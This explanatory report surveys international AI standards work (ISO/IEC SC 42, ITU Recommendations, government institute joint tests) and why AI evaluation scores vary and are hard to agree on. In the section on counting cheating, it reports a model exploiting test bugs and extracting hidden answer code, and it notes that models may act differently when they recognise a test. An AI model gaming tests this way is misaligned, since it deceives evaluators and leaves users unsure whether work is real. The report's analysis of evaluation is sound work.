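At the end of 2026, the main international documents on AI either set out how organisations should manage it or describe in general terms how to test it. None sets a score that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) must reach to count as safe. ISO and IEC write most of these documents through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, and the ITU has published two Recommendations on assessing large models. Separately, a network of government institutes ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025, mainly to learn why testers get different results.

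### The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI

SC 42, part of JTC 1, first met in Beijing in April 2018. ANSI, the American national body, runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, also from the United States, has been chair from the start. ISO lists his term as ending in 2027, and he cannot serve another because chairs are limited to nine years.

The subcommittee had 49 participating members (P-members) and 26 observing members (O-members) in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). If all 49 P-members vote, a draft standard needs 33 of them in favour, so 17 can stop it. More than a third of the 75 national bodies come from developing countries. Fewer than 75 take part in person or online. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies, about half of the membership, attended the April 2026 plenary in Singapore.

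Organisations that contribute as liaisons include the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, the engineering consortium that publishes AI tests. ISO's list of liaisons does not include the Frontier Model Forum or the network of government institutes, but staff from either can still join the drafting if a national body appoints them as experts.

By September 2025 SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, on subjects from data quality to the environmental effects of AI. Some of its basic texts have not kept up with the technology. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from 2022, and in June 2026 ISO still listed the standard's amendment on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) as a draft. One working group's plan puts a "potential AGI related topic" at least five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means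 AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

### Rules for organisations

SC 42's best-known document is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that govern how the organisation develops or uses AI. To comply, a company must, for example, assess its risks, decide who is responsible for them and correct problems it finds.

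Several other documents support this standard. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It makes audits more consistent, but auditors still assess an organisation rather than its AI systems.

### Documents about testing

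SC 42 also writes documents on testing AI systems. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure classification performance, such as how often a spam filter sorts email correctly. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of system behind most modern AI. Its methods include mathematical proof and statistics, though the part on statistics was still a draft in June 2026. Such methods are easier to write for a system that chooses from a fixed list of answers than for a chatbot that can reply to a question in countless ways.

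ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 gives an overview of how to test any AI system. BSI, the British national body, has a proposal on its website, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, which describes the specification's guidance as high-level and identifies a gap for systems that generate text.

In July 2026 ISO and IEC published a Technical Report on benchmarking, ISO/IEC TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*. It defines a benchmark as a reference point for comparisons, which is closer to a target score than to the fixed set of tasks that AI researchers usually mean. The report considers whether such targets should depend on how complex a system is and where people use it. For example, a bank that estimates customers' income to decide on housing loans might need stricter targets than a company that uses a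 simple income estimate to place advertisements. The report reviews frameworks for making such distinctions and identifies gaps in them. Technical Reports cannot contain requirements, so it cannot make any target mandatory.

### Singapore's proposal for generative AI

Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would deal more directly with chatbots and similar systems that produce text from a written prompt. It would explain how to assess their quality, including their safety, through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or mistaken answers.

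In June 2026 ISO listed the project at the preparatory stage, where a working group writes the draft. The document will be a Technical Specification, so only P-members will vote on it. Some of the texts it builds on are also unfinished, including another part of the series, on red teaming, and ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems.

According to BSI's page, the specification will be qualitative. It will set out the main concerns an assessment should address, but not details such as a minimum number of prompts. It will cover only red teaming that uses prompts, not attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.

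The stated aim is to make results reproducible and comparable, but that will be difficult if testers choose their own sample sizes. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 500, on average. A laboratory that tries 200 prompts has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers, while one that tries 5,000 should expect about ten. Both could follow a qualitative specification and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. However, if the specification sets no number, a hospital and a games company can choose tests that suit their risks, and the text may take longer to become outdated.

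The project is still a draft, and the ITU approved a text on benchmarks for large models more than a year before the Singapore plenary. The Singaporean authorities nevertheless call the project the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, and the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia repeats the claim.

### The ITU's two Recommendations

The ITU's texts deal with foundation models, which learn from broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are an example. Recommendation F.748.44 covers benchmarks for these models, and F.748.77 sets out a general framework for assessing them. Both come from Study Group 21, which works on multimedia.

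ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) names four editors for F.748.44, and ITU names seven for F.748.77. Neither entry lists the editors' employers or any supporting members, so readers cannot tell from these entries which companies or governments worked on or supported the drafts.

Both drafts went through the alternative approval process, in which a text can pass without a vote if nobody objects:

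| | F.748.44 | F.748.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the work programme | 19 June 2024 | 22 August 2023 |
| Consent in the study group | 24 January 2025 | 17 October 2025 |
| Approval | 16 March 2025 | 14 December 2025 |
| Days from consent to approval | 51 | 58 |

A draft that goes through every stage needs at least 12 weeks, so neither text met prolonged opposition. Members may have agreed with the texts, or few of them may have studied a voluntary document closely.

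F.748.44 sets requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. According to ITU's table of contents, it also describes automated and manual evaluation. F.748.77 sets out the steps for testing a model. *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, explains that testers first analyse what they need to assess and prepare the data and equipment, then run the tests and analyse the results, which they may publish. They assess functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and how well the model suits real uses. Their tools should give consistent results, disclose the metrics and not favour particular models.

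These are fairly general test methods. Neither the table of contents nor CADE's account mentions a minimum score or a limit on dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

There is little sign that anyone uses the Recommendations. No major developer appears to have published results under either of them, and no regulator appears to have made them mandatory. F.748.77 came out only in March 2026, so it has had little time to be adopted. ITU presents this family of standards as a guide for testing and choosing products, and a telecoms company could use them for that without disclosing it.

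### The American project on frontier AI

Work on standards for the most dangerous AI abilities has started in the United States. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, researchers and civil society groups to help write a framework for risks specific to frontier AI, including advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited American committee for information technology standards, is running the project as INCITS 594202x.

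The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the project. Some of the companies the framework is meant to guide therefore have an interest in what it requires, and they also know a lot about the systems. Other groups can join the drafting, but a small charity may struggle to send as many experts as a large company.

The framework will cover how an organisation manages risk "across the full risk management lifecycle". ANSI's announcement does not mention a specific test method or a limit that would stop a company from releasing a model. The framework could still require a company to set its own limits and explain how it checks them.

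The project is national, so its result will not automatically become an international standard. ANSI, the American national body, could propose it to SC 42 but would not get an extra vote for serving as the secretariat.

### The Seoul Statement

ISO, IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement in December 2025, at a summit on AI standards in Seoul. They committed to considering the social effects of AI as well as the technology when they develop standards, and to paying more attention to human rights. They also promised to include more kinds of participants and to help countries build expertise in AI.

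The statement sets no requirements for companies and contains no test method or pass mark. It also leaves the three organisations' voting rules unchanged, so a text that passes in the ITU does not become an ISO/IEC standard. It may help the organisations avoid duplicate work, which is a risk. ITU lists SC 42 as a liaison for F.748.77, but SC 42 is preparing its own documents on evaluating language systems.

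### How the documents compare

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard | An organisation's management of AI |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Published standard | Guidance for organisations on assessing impacts |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published standard | Requirements for certifiers of AI management systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published specification | Test methods, in overview |
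| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | In preparation in June 2026 | Test methods for systems that generate text |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Published report | Information about benchmarking |
| ITU F.748.44 | Approved Recommendation | Test methods for foundation models |
| ITU F.748.77 | Approved Recommendation | The general process of testing foundation models |
| INCITS 594202x | American project, under way in June 2026 | An organisation's management of frontier risks |
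| Seoul Statement | Joint declaration | Commitments by ISO, IEC and the ITU |

MLCommons comes closer to setting a pass mark with AILuminate, a benchmark it launched in December 2024. AILuminate counts how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts about subjects such as violent crime, and compares the result with a reference based on openly available models. If the reference gives 20 unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts, a chatbot that gives nine is rated "very good", and one that gives 70 is rated "poor". But MLCommons is a private consortium, and a poor rating does not prevent a company from selling its chatbot.

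### The network of government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their agreement, the Seoul Statement of Intent, is separate from the standards bodies' 2025 statement. The institutes' network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

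In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Its members at that point were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two of the institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

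The network is not based on a treaty, and its founding mission statement has no voting procedure. Members cooperate by agreement and choose which projects to join. At their first meeting, they supported a joint statement that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve a range of interested groups. These principles do not bind developers or members.

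Some members have legal powers of their own. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It gets those powers from EU law, and the network cannot use them.

The network has so few members that it probably would not count as an international body under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, so governments would not have to base their rules on a test method it published. The network could instead take its methods to SC 42, where some of its work has already had an influence. Singapore's proposal cites the first two joint tests as examples of how institutes combine different ways of evaluating a model.

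### What the joint tests found

| Date | Led by | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, hallucinations, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two models with open weights | Safety in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | A mix of open and closed models | Data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, all with AI agents |

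The pilot in November 2024 used a Meta model that anyone could download. The pilot looked at closed-domain hallucination, among other subjects. This occurs when a model makes claims that are not supported by the document it is supposed to rely on. The institutes found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could the techniques companies use to make a model run more efficiently.

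Suppose one institute runs the full version of a model and another rents a compressed version from a cloud company. The compressed version stores the model's internal numbers less precisely, which saves memory but can change some answers. The institutes would report scores for slightly different systems under the same model name. To compare them, they would need to record the exact version they tested and how they ran it.

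For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and some tested whether the models could resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People and another language model both assessed the answers.

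The safeguards did not work equally well in every language or for every type of harm. The judge's reliability also varied, which makes the differences harder to interpret. For example, if a model gives 20 harmful answers out of 100 in both English and Telugu, but the judge catches 18 of them in English and only 12 in Telugu, the model will look safer in Telugu.

Translation also caused problems. A literal translation can make a natural request sound odd, or refer to a law or custom that does not exist where the language is spoken. The model may then respond to the strange wording rather than the danger. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for the people who assess answers, and more thorough checks of the judge's instructions.

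The third exercise tested AI agents, which can complete a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching files or sending messages. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. Both used tasks from existing public benchmarks. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how well each model did, so the exercise is weak evidence about which agents are safe.

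Testers have to make more choices that can change a score when they evaluate agents, including how many attempts to allow, which tools the agent can use and how long it may work. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three. An institute that allows one attempt would therefore report a very different result for the same agent than one that allows three.

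The participant lists for the second and third exercises name all ten of the network's members except the United States. In late 2024, the American and British institutes worked together outside the network to test an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. Those tests depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

The exercises showed several reasons why results differ, but produced no rule for how close two institutes' scores must be to count as the same. In more established fields, laboratories test the same material and use the spread of their results to estimate how much a measurement normally varies between laboratories. A buyer can then tell whether a difference between two reports is likely to matter. The institutes would need to repeat an identical AI test many times to produce a comparable figure, and repeat the process whenever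 the model or the test changed substantially.

### The jobs nobody does yet

International bodies have begun to write documents that apply to frontier AI, and government institutes have tested models together. No organization yet certifies internationally that a frontier model meets a safety standard, or accredits laboratories to test such models under a shared international scheme.

Management systems can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and Rajah & Tann Asia mentions a Singaporean accreditation programme for that standard. Neither certification nor accreditation establishes that a particular model is safe.

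SC 42 is also writing ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. ISO listed it as a draft standard in June 2026. After it is published, somebody would still have to create a scheme for frontier models, choose the tests and set the limits. Accreditors could start from ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for the competence of laboratories, but they would also need agreed test methods to check a laboratory's work against.

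## Why is it hard to agree on what an AI evaluation measures?

An AI model's score depends partly on the instructions it is given, the tools and computing budget the tester allows, and the rules for marking answers. Testers can therefore get very different results from the same model, whereas two laboratories measuring the pins of a plug should get nearly the same figures. In 2026, the choice of test software moved one leading model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the choice of marking rule moved another's from about 11 hours to more than 270. Some widely used benchmarks also contain faulty questions, and tests with the same name often rank models differently. Even a reliable score does not show whether a model is safe enough.

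When two laboratories test AI models in different ways, the mismatch can go unnoticed for a long time because it causes no obvious failure. Roberts and Ziosi contrast this with railways, where everyone notices if two countries lay tracks of different widths because the train has to stop at the border.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

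To run the test, ARC Prize needs a harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

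ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Four of them are shown here, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
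| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest effort setting, 34 points more than at the highest setting without the adapter. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI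 has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

The two organisations want to know different things. ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same simple conditions, and thinks that a future AI that learns as well as a human should cope with them. OpenAI recommends testing a model with the settings its customers use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, allows for both aims. It advises testers to mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but to adapt prompts and settings to the model if they want to find out what it can do.

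A standard for comparing companies' models should therefore specify the result from the Standard harness. A standard for estimating what people could do with Astra should specify the Provider Adapter result, because a lower score would understate the model's abilities. In both cases the report should state the harness and the reasoning effort. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. Without labels, readers can easily compare results from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra was 62.7 per cent.

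Even the higher score may not be the best a model can achieve. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planning tools. Someone can always try a better harness, so a standard that requires a model's best performance has to specify how much effort testers must put into finding it.

### How to count cheating

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this from the model's results on over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. If a model completes most one-hour tasks, half of the eight-hour tasks and few longer ones, its horizon is about eight hours. Those hours are the time a person would need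 and do not show how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also points out.

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

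| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators may not know whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure or a success assumes an answer, while discarding it loses data. Discarding such attempts left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider the figure from any of the three methods robust.

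A standard could require every laboratory to count cheating as failure. Results would still differ if some laboratories were better at detecting it, because a laboratory that misses a cheat counts it as a success and reports a longer horizon. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Reporting the cheating rate separately would help, because a company that wants to use the model for programming needs to know whether it will fake a solution, and the horizon alone doesn't show this.

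METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Faulty questions

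SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and then automated tests hidden from the model check the result. OpenAI created this set in 2024 from a larger one, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove the faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent) still had serious flaws. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name that was not in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were missing from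 the description.

The figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall defect rate would be 16.4 per cent. But some of them may also be defective, because a test that accepts bad solutions makes a problem easier to pass, and OpenAI's selection would tend to miss such problems.

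The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This makes faulty questions worse, because a model that has memorized the expected function name passes where one that solves the problem differently fails. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

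OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, found 249 (34.1 per cent). Only the flagged tasks were reviewed this closely, so there may be more broken tasks among the other 445.

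The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. These passes may include good solutions to badly described problems, incomplete solutions that the tests failed to catch, and copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

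OpenAI was auditing tests that rank its own products, and it benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. However, it also reported faults that made scores too high and signs that its own models had seen the answers. It described its method in enough detail for others to try something similar. An independent auditor should check a random sample of all the tasks, including those OpenAI's filter passed, before a standards body relies on the estimate.

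### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A benchmark can have no faulty questions and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or tendency a test is supposed to measure. For example, a mathematics exam designed for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

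*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2 per cent defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately. The review covers articles published up to 2024, and practice may have improved since.

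In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order. After excluding eight benchmarks that did not separate the models well or had formatting problems, they found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some pairs of benchmarks on bias, or on refusing harmful requests, ranked models in roughly opposite orders.

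One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. A company could therefore improve its model's score on BBQ by making the model better at reasoning.

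A test's format also affected how AI models ranked. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. In particular, benchmarks that used another AI model to judge free-form answers tended to rank models similarly.

Tests of bias may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several distinct tendencies, so weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad. A model could treat job applicants fairly and still write stories full of stereotypes. If bias does cover several tendencies, a standard that only tells laboratories to "test for bias" lets each of them measure something different. ISO and IEC have avoided part of this problem in their Technical Report on bias, which, according to Roberts and Ziosi, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with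 fairness.

Some dangers hardly appear in public tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities of concern under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6 per cent dealt with the tendency to make things up. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Developers and institutes may test for these abilities privately, but a standards body could not assemble tests for them from the public questions in that analysis. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

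### From a score to a pass mark

Even if every laboratory agrees that a model correctly answers 70 out of 100 questions about growing dangerous viruses, a regulator cannot tell from this score alone whether the company should release it. The model might teach a novice a great deal but a trained virologist nothing new. The company may have added safeguards that block such answers, but a determined user might get around them. People also have to decide how much extra risk to accept in return for a model that helps with medical research. Two governments could accept the score and still disagree on any of these points.

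Engineers in other fields set limits by estimating how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. They might, for example, allow a safety device one dangerous failure in ten million hours of use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found little similar reasoning. In 79 per cent of them, the main or only result was a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

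Yu and colleagues propose a way to bring test results closer to real risk:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8 per cent of harmful test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, these subjects made up 0.05 and 0.14 per cent of requests. The formula gives about one unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and seven for hate, a much larger difference than the refusal rates suggest. (The paper's results for two other categories do not follow from its formula, so its table needs correcting.)

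The formula works best for harms that occur fairly often. It is little help in assessing a rare attacker who studies a model's weaknesses and needs to succeed only once. It also leaves out how serious each harm is, so it is not enough by itself to set a pass mark.

To judge whether a model is safe, evaluators have to consider particular threats. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor with respect to the dangers that AI could automate AI research or could copy itself and operate outside human control. The same horizon would be of little use in judging whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. For that danger, a higher score on a test of scientific knowledge could mean that a model is less safe, even though the same score might make a university want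 to buy it.

### Agreeing on procedure first

A standards body could set rules for running AI tests and reporting the results, and leave the limits until later or to governments. A committee can similarly agree on where to place the sensor on a kettle's handle before it agrees on a maximum temperature. Roberts and Ziosi recommend a similar division, in which the traditional standards bodies concentrate on well-established procedures and management practices and leave detailed test methods to organisations that can work faster.

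In January 2026 the American standards agency NIST published draft guidance and asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the network of government institutes built on that draft in its own guide. The network advises testers to define what they want to measure, record the model version and settings, keep full logs, repeat each question and report the uncertainty. If an AI model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its decisions. All ten members put their names to the guide although their laws on AI differ, which suggests that governments can agree on how to test AI without agreeing on what limits to set.

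The NAAIMES guide is voluntary. It does not cover the interpretation of results, or tests of safeguards, of a model's tendencies or of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also excludes tests of AI agents, though NAAIMES says many of the guide's practices apply to them. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks both test agents, so the guide does not fully cover the cases in which the choice of method changed the result most.

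Reporting rules would have helped in some of these cases. A reader who saw the harness next to each ARC-AGI-3 score would have known not to compare 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent. But reporting uncertainty can give false confidence. With 731 tasks and a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for SWE-bench Pro is about three points either way. That interval accounts for the limited number of tasks but not for the possibility that 30 per cent of them are broken. NIST has tested better statistical methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. These methods often estimate the uncertainty more precisely, but they cannot correct flawed questions.

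Good procedures can also conflict. To find out what a model can do, testers adjust their prompts on some questions and save the rest for the final score. The network suggests saving 20 to 30 per cent as a starting point. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the testers save 25, a score of 60 per cent has a confidence interval from about 41 to 79 per cent. Saving more questions would narrow the interval but leave fewer for finding the best prompts.

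The bigger difficulty is that the right procedure depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital choosing a chatbot should test it with the safeguards on, while a government worried about theft of the model should test it with the safeguards off. A standards body can require both to report how they ran their tests without deciding which danger matters more, so reporting rules are the easiest place to start. It could then publish separate procedures for comparing products and for finding the most dangerous thing a model can do. For the second, it would have to specify how much time, money and skill the testers should use, which depends on the kind of attacker they are meant to represent.

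## Why do governments and companies disagree over AI standards?

Governments and companies would disagree over AI standards even if every laboratory got the same result from a test, because any standard suits some of them better than others. Two rivals that need compatible products both gain from a single standard and argue only about whose to use. With a safety standard, each may do better by letting the other pay for precautions, so someone has to check that both comply. AI standards raise both problems. Most countries on the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI law share that law, but the committee still missed two deadlines, and the EU postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

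### Two kinds of conflict

Suppose countries A and B each have a format for recording AI test results. Their laboratories can exchange results only if both countries use the same format. Each country prefers its own because its laboratories already have the software for it. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

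| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The two countries could argue for years about which format to adopt. But once they settle on A's, B's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it went back to its own format. Neither country then has a reason to cheat, so nobody needs to inspect their laboratories.

Suppose each of two countries can make its companies run expensive safety tests before they release a model. An untested model can harm both countries, for example by helping criminals attack computer networks. A country that doesn't require the tests saves its companies money and lets them release models sooner.

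| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not test | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by not testing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore skip the tests and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both tested. A promise to test does not help much, because each still gains by breaking it.

A penalty can change this if inspectors detect enough violations. If a country that skips the tests is caught with probability p and then loses F points, it loses pF points on average. Testing is the better choice if pF is greater than 1, so inspectors have to catch more than a quarter of violations when the penalty is four points and more than half when it is two.

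The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that conflicts over communications were mostly of the first kind. Governments disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing, such as the cells worth 3 and 2 in the first table. He attributed the results to states' interests and relative power. States created common rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, which none of them could settle alone, but not for radio broadcasting or observing the earth by satellite, where power was uneven and they disagreed on basic principles.

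In *The New Global Rulers*, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of businesses in several countries to study influence in private rule-making bodies, including ISO and IEC, which they say produce 85 per cent of international product standards. They found that a country's influence depended on whether its own standards organisations could supply information in time and present a single position, not on its economic power. Their chapter on ISO and IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, adds that the procedures reward countries that get involved early, before anyone contests the text.

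The two accounts may differ partly because the ITU and ISO work differently. Governments bargain directly in the ITU and can threaten to walk out, while an ISO committee spends most of its time on drafts, which gives a prepared delegation an advantage.

### How well the contrast holds up

Members of communications bodies have fought over much more than whose format to use. The dispute over terminal dues was about money, and it nearly led the United States to leave the Universal Postal Union. Some communications rules also protect other countries from harm. For example, a state may gain by letting a station transmit on a frequency that the plan gives to its neighbour, which is the problem in the second table.

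AI safety standards affect which companies can sell in which countries. Mattli and Büthe, in *Setting International Standards*, describe standards as one of the most important non-tariff barriers to trade. Suppose country A's companies can easily pass A's safety test but would need a year of work to pass country B's, and the reverse is true for B's companies. The two countries would first argue over whose test to adopt, as in the first table. After they agreed, each would still be tempted to let its own companies skip the test.

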